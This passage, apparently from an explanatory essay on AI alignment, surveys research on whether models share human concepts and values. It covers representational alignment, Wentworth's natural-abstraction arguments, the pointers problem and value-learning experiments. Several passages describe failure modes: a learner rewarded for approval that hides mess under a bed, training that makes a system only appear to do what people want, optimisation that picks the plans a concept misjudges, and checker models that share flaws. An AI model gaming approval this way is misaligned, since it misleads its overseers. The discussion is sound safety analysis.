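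Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how a mismatch slows learning. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat than a truck?", and the learner interprets each answer in its own similarity structure. Let *ε* be the probability that the learner's structure gives the opposite answer to the teacher's. Each answer then carries at most

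1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

bits of usable information.

| Share of answers that conflict | Usable bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 times as many |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

When more than half the answers are backwards, learning gets easier again, because a learner that knows this can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts that learners with a moderate match do worst. It treats conflicts as random noise, which more answers can overcome. But a real mismatch may affect the same cases every time, and more answers about those cases wouldn't help.

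Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The table shows how accurately three groups of models classified unusual images: the five that matched the human judgments most closely, the five nearest the average and the five that matched least closely.

| Images | Closest to people | Average | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that tend to fool classifiers | 60% | 10% | 31% |
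| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Learning new categories from a few examples followed the same pattern. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that a close match with people is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary. Their theory may not explain the models furthest from people, though, because it would require those models to get most comparisons backwards, which would be odd for a competent classifier. One family of models, BEiT, matched people very poorly and learned well from few examples, so design or training could be responsible.

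The benefit also depended on the subject. It was smaller for pictures of clothing than for ordinary photographs, and smaller still for handwritten digits. For a problem such as protein folding, a human similarity structure may not help at all. It is more likely to help with human values, because people set the standard the learner has to meet.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a system that has learned only to predict the world might already contain the concepts people care about, so teaching it human values would only require pointing to the right one.

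Wentworth starts with an extreme case, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people. The simulation contains their values, since it predicts everything they do. But nobody could use it to give an AI a goal without knowing which patterns of molecules amount to a value. Similarly, a forest simulated this way contains trees but has no variable for "tree". Neural networks are more convenient because some have a single neuron, or a direction in the space of a few neurons, that responds to trees. His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, which lets a network avoid tracking every molecule.

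If a predictive network represents human values in a similarly simple way, a second system learning from human feedback could do well quickly by relying on the network's ready-made model of what people value.

Feedback records what people approve of, which may differ from what they value. Suppose people rate 1,000 photographs of rooms that a robot has tidied, and in 20 of them the robot has hidden the mess under the bed. A learner that predicts the ratings from real tidiness gets 980 right. One that predicts them from how tidy the room looks gets all 1,000. Accurate records of the ratings therefore favour the wrong concept. Wentworth hopes that feedback could be noisy enough to hide this difference and still good enough to lead the learner to human values. He accepts that no such level of noise may exist. It is probably harder to find for more capable systems, because a system that models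 people well will also model how they rate things.

Wentworth put the chance that predictive systems end up with a simple representation of human values at about 70%, and the chance that later training then uses it at 10% to 20%. Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These are one researcher's guesses, and his main doubt was whether a model that contained the concept would end up acting on it. The failure he most expected was that training would shape a system to look as if it did what people want. *Convergence of abstractions* presents a similar plan more modestly, as a possible stage in a longer programme that would be far from sufficient on its own for a safe superintelligence.

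### The things people value and value itself

A person may care about trees, strangers and liberty. A model could represent all three without representing how much that person cares about each, or which should take priority when they conflict. *Alignment By Default* refers to human values, but Wentworth has since said that his 70% estimate was the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he has raised it to at least 85%. He is less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures.

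Similarly, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, a specific moral outlook such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but some parts of human values plausibly are, as are some of the things those values depend on. Sharing concepts of those things with an AI would help, but it wouldn't settle every question of value. Two people can agree on what a forest and a hospital are and still disagree about whether to clear the forest to build the hospital.

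People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI also has to use a small sample of actions to predict values it has never seen anyone act on. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. De Font-Reaulx objects to the common practice of giving each outcome a single number for how much a person wants it, because people's values form a hierarchy and a single number loses that structure. For example, one commuter may take the bus because it is cheap and another because it pollutes less. Both prefer the bus to driving, but only their reasons predict who would accept a free ride in a petrol car.

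### The pointers problem

People's values refer to things in their own picture of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that these are mostly things people infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is happy. They care about the friend's actual life, even though they may never learn anything about it.

Partial agreement makes it risky for an AI to learn values from people's reactions. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

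Adopting the person's own model of the world doesn't solve the problem, because that model may be wrong. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI believes in ghosts, it will predict the world badly, but if it doesn't, nothing in its model corresponds to what the person wants to be happy. Trees are easier because examining one tree tells you something about the next, so even a learner with a very different model has reason to notice what they have in common.

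*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem of *ontology identification*, which is finding the parts of an AI's model that correspond to the things in a person's model. *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?* suggests that natural abstraction could solve this problem for the things people's values depend on. If an AI had the same concept of "person" as we do, nobody would need to define the word for it. Sharing a concept in this way seems most plausible for physical things. If a system has refined or replaced a concept, somebody still has to work out how to translate between its version and ours.

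A person's model of the world can also be incomplete in ordinary ways. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building, but she doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

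A more careful observer considers both what Alice wants and what she knows. If the observer starts with even odds on each, three of the four equally likely combinations would send her to the restaurant, and she prefers the restaurant in two of those three. Seeing her go there therefore raises the probability that she prefers it only from 1/2 to 2/3. If Alice later chooses the bakery on a street where both places are open, the observer can work out that she preferred the bakery all along and didn't know about the building.

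Rane and colleagues tested the two kinds of observer in simple mazes. In the hardest case, a simulated person overlooked the shortcuts and reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The observer that considered only preferences was confident but wrong, while the one that also considered the person's understanding was right. A hundred human participants shown the same paths reasoned much like the second observer.

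However, the successful observer had the advantage of choosing between two possible ways of understanding the maze, one of which was right. Nobody has a similar list of possibilities for how people understand "harm".

### When the errors get the highest scores

Suppose an AI's concept of an acceptable plan agrees with the human one on 990 of 1,000 options. The other ten are plans that the AI accepts but people would reject. If the AI happens to score those ten highest and picks the option with the top score, it will always pick one of them, even though its concept is 99% accurate.

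The danger depends on where the errors fall in the ranking and on how strongly the AI optimises.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of an error if the errors rank highest | Chance of an error if they are unrelated to the score |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | 100% | 1% |
| At random from the top 100 | 10% | 1% |
| At random from the top 500 | 2% | 1% |
| At random from all 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

Choosing from a wider set of plans is a mild form of optimisation. It makes an error less likely when errors rank highest, but the AI also passes over some of the best acceptable plans.

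Errors will often correlate with the score, because overestimating a plan moves it up the ranking. The AI can still choose well. Suppose each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an average true value about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the best plan. The result is much worse if most errors are tiny and a few are enormous, because the most overestimated plans then fill the top of the ranking.

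Image classifiers seem to have errors of this second kind. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that, even without an attack, classifiers stop matching human judgment when someone searches for the image they score as most apple-like. Such images rarely turn up by chance, so the errors do little harm until something searches for them.

A second model could check the first one's choice as a safeguard. If it misjudged bad plans only 1% of the time, independently of the first, it would catch nearly all the errors. The more models converge, the weaker this safeguard becomes, because two models that share a non-human concept, as classifiers fooled by the same images seem to, could both approve the same bad plan.

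Rane and colleagues note that people themselves often differ over complex concepts such as love or democracy, and adjust their understanding by talking. They argue that AI systems should adapt to people in the same way. This would help with any mismatch that somebody notices, but nobody would object to a flawed plan that looks excellent to everyone.

### Experiments on learning values

Wynn and colleagues tested whether judging similarity more as people do helps a learner acquire human values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, and other people rated how similar the actions were. The researchers also used each of twenty language models to produce a table of similarities between the same actions. The tables'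 correlations with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest.

A simple learning program then used one of these tables. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received approximately the human rating for that action. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

The table determines how the learner extends what it knows. Suppose it has learned that stealing candy rates 10 for morality and buying coffee rates 60, and must estimate the rating for stealing a quarter. In a simplified version, it averages the two known ratings, weighted by each action's similarity to the new one. With weights of 0.9 for the candy and 0.1 for the coffee, the estimate is 15. If its table instead groups the coffee and the quarter together, mainly because both involve small sums of money in a shop, the weights might be 0.3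 and 0.7, and the estimate rises to 45.

For most qualities, learners whose tables were closer to the human one chose better among the new actions.

| Quality | Correlation between the human match and the average rating of the new actions chosen |
|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.41 |
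| Fairness | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 |

Wynn and colleagues found no statistically significant result for difficulty. They suspect that how hard an action seems depends too much on the person's own abilities. If so, a human-like similarity structure helps a model learn a quality only to the extent that people agree about it. The study's raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States, so its results can't show how far the benefit extends to values that differ between cultures.

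Better language models might have both more human-like tables and other advantages, so the correlations alone don't show that the match caused the improvement. Wynn and colleagues got better evidence of a cause by blending each model's table with the human one in small steps, which improved the learners for every model. But when people judge how alike two actions are, they may already consider whether both are wrong, in which case the human table contains part of the answer.

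When asked to choose actions directly, nine chat models made almost no bad choices, and the correlation between their human match and their average rating was only 0.10. Their developers had already trained them on human preferences, which left little room for a difference to show. The task is also easy because a person wrote all 50 actions, so no learner could search for an extreme option on which its concept is wrong.

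### Whether "good" is a natural abstraction

The essay on convergent abstraction reports that some people see Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, as a sign that training can find a general and perhaps natural abstraction of good. If they are right, people could hand decisions to AI systems with more confidence. If the abstraction is only convergent, a model's concept of good may match ours in many cases but still differ from it under strong optimisation, as happens with the concept of an apple. The essay leaves open which is true.

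"Good" might not be a natural abstraction, because evolution assembled human values from many separate tendencies that helped our ancestors reproduce, and such a collection need not have a short summary. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth replies that evolution also produced trees, which are just as messy inside. "Tree" is still a natural abstraction because it captures what you can learn about other trees from studying one. This reply works for values to the extent that people share them. For example, you can predict most people's horror at torture from one person's, but you can't predict their views on inheritance tax that way.

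A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* used human social evolution to argue for the middle position. On this view, moral instincts are adaptations to life as an intelligent primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. All human cultures have that history, so they converge on similar ideas of good. Intelligent insects with a very different social structure might not share those ideas.

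Another commenter replied that moral instincts, which determine what someone wants to do, are different from moral concepts, which determine how they sort the world. People have concepts of both selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic.

The reply removes one obstacle to the hopeful argument. A language model doesn't need a primate's history to learn what people call generous. But if a system can have the concept without the instinct, having the concept gives it no reason to be generous, and that was the step Wentworth doubted most. Instincts may also help people apply moral concepts in new cases. Most people would react at once to an undertaker who doubles the price of the last coffin in town. A system without such reactions has to extend the concept from the cases it has read about. Larger models' word ratings came no closer to people's on two dimensions,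 emotion and animacy. Both could matter here, because they bear on what hurts and who can be hurt.

A third commenter doubted that different kinds of agents would all arrive at the human idea of good, but thought it might be a natural abstraction for anyone trying to predict humans. That would explain why language models learn it, but it offers less assurance about training that rewards a system for results. For similar reasons, the essay's author is wary of adding more reinforcement learning after a model has learned from human text. If the model's idea of good only partly matches ours, that training could find and exploit the differences.
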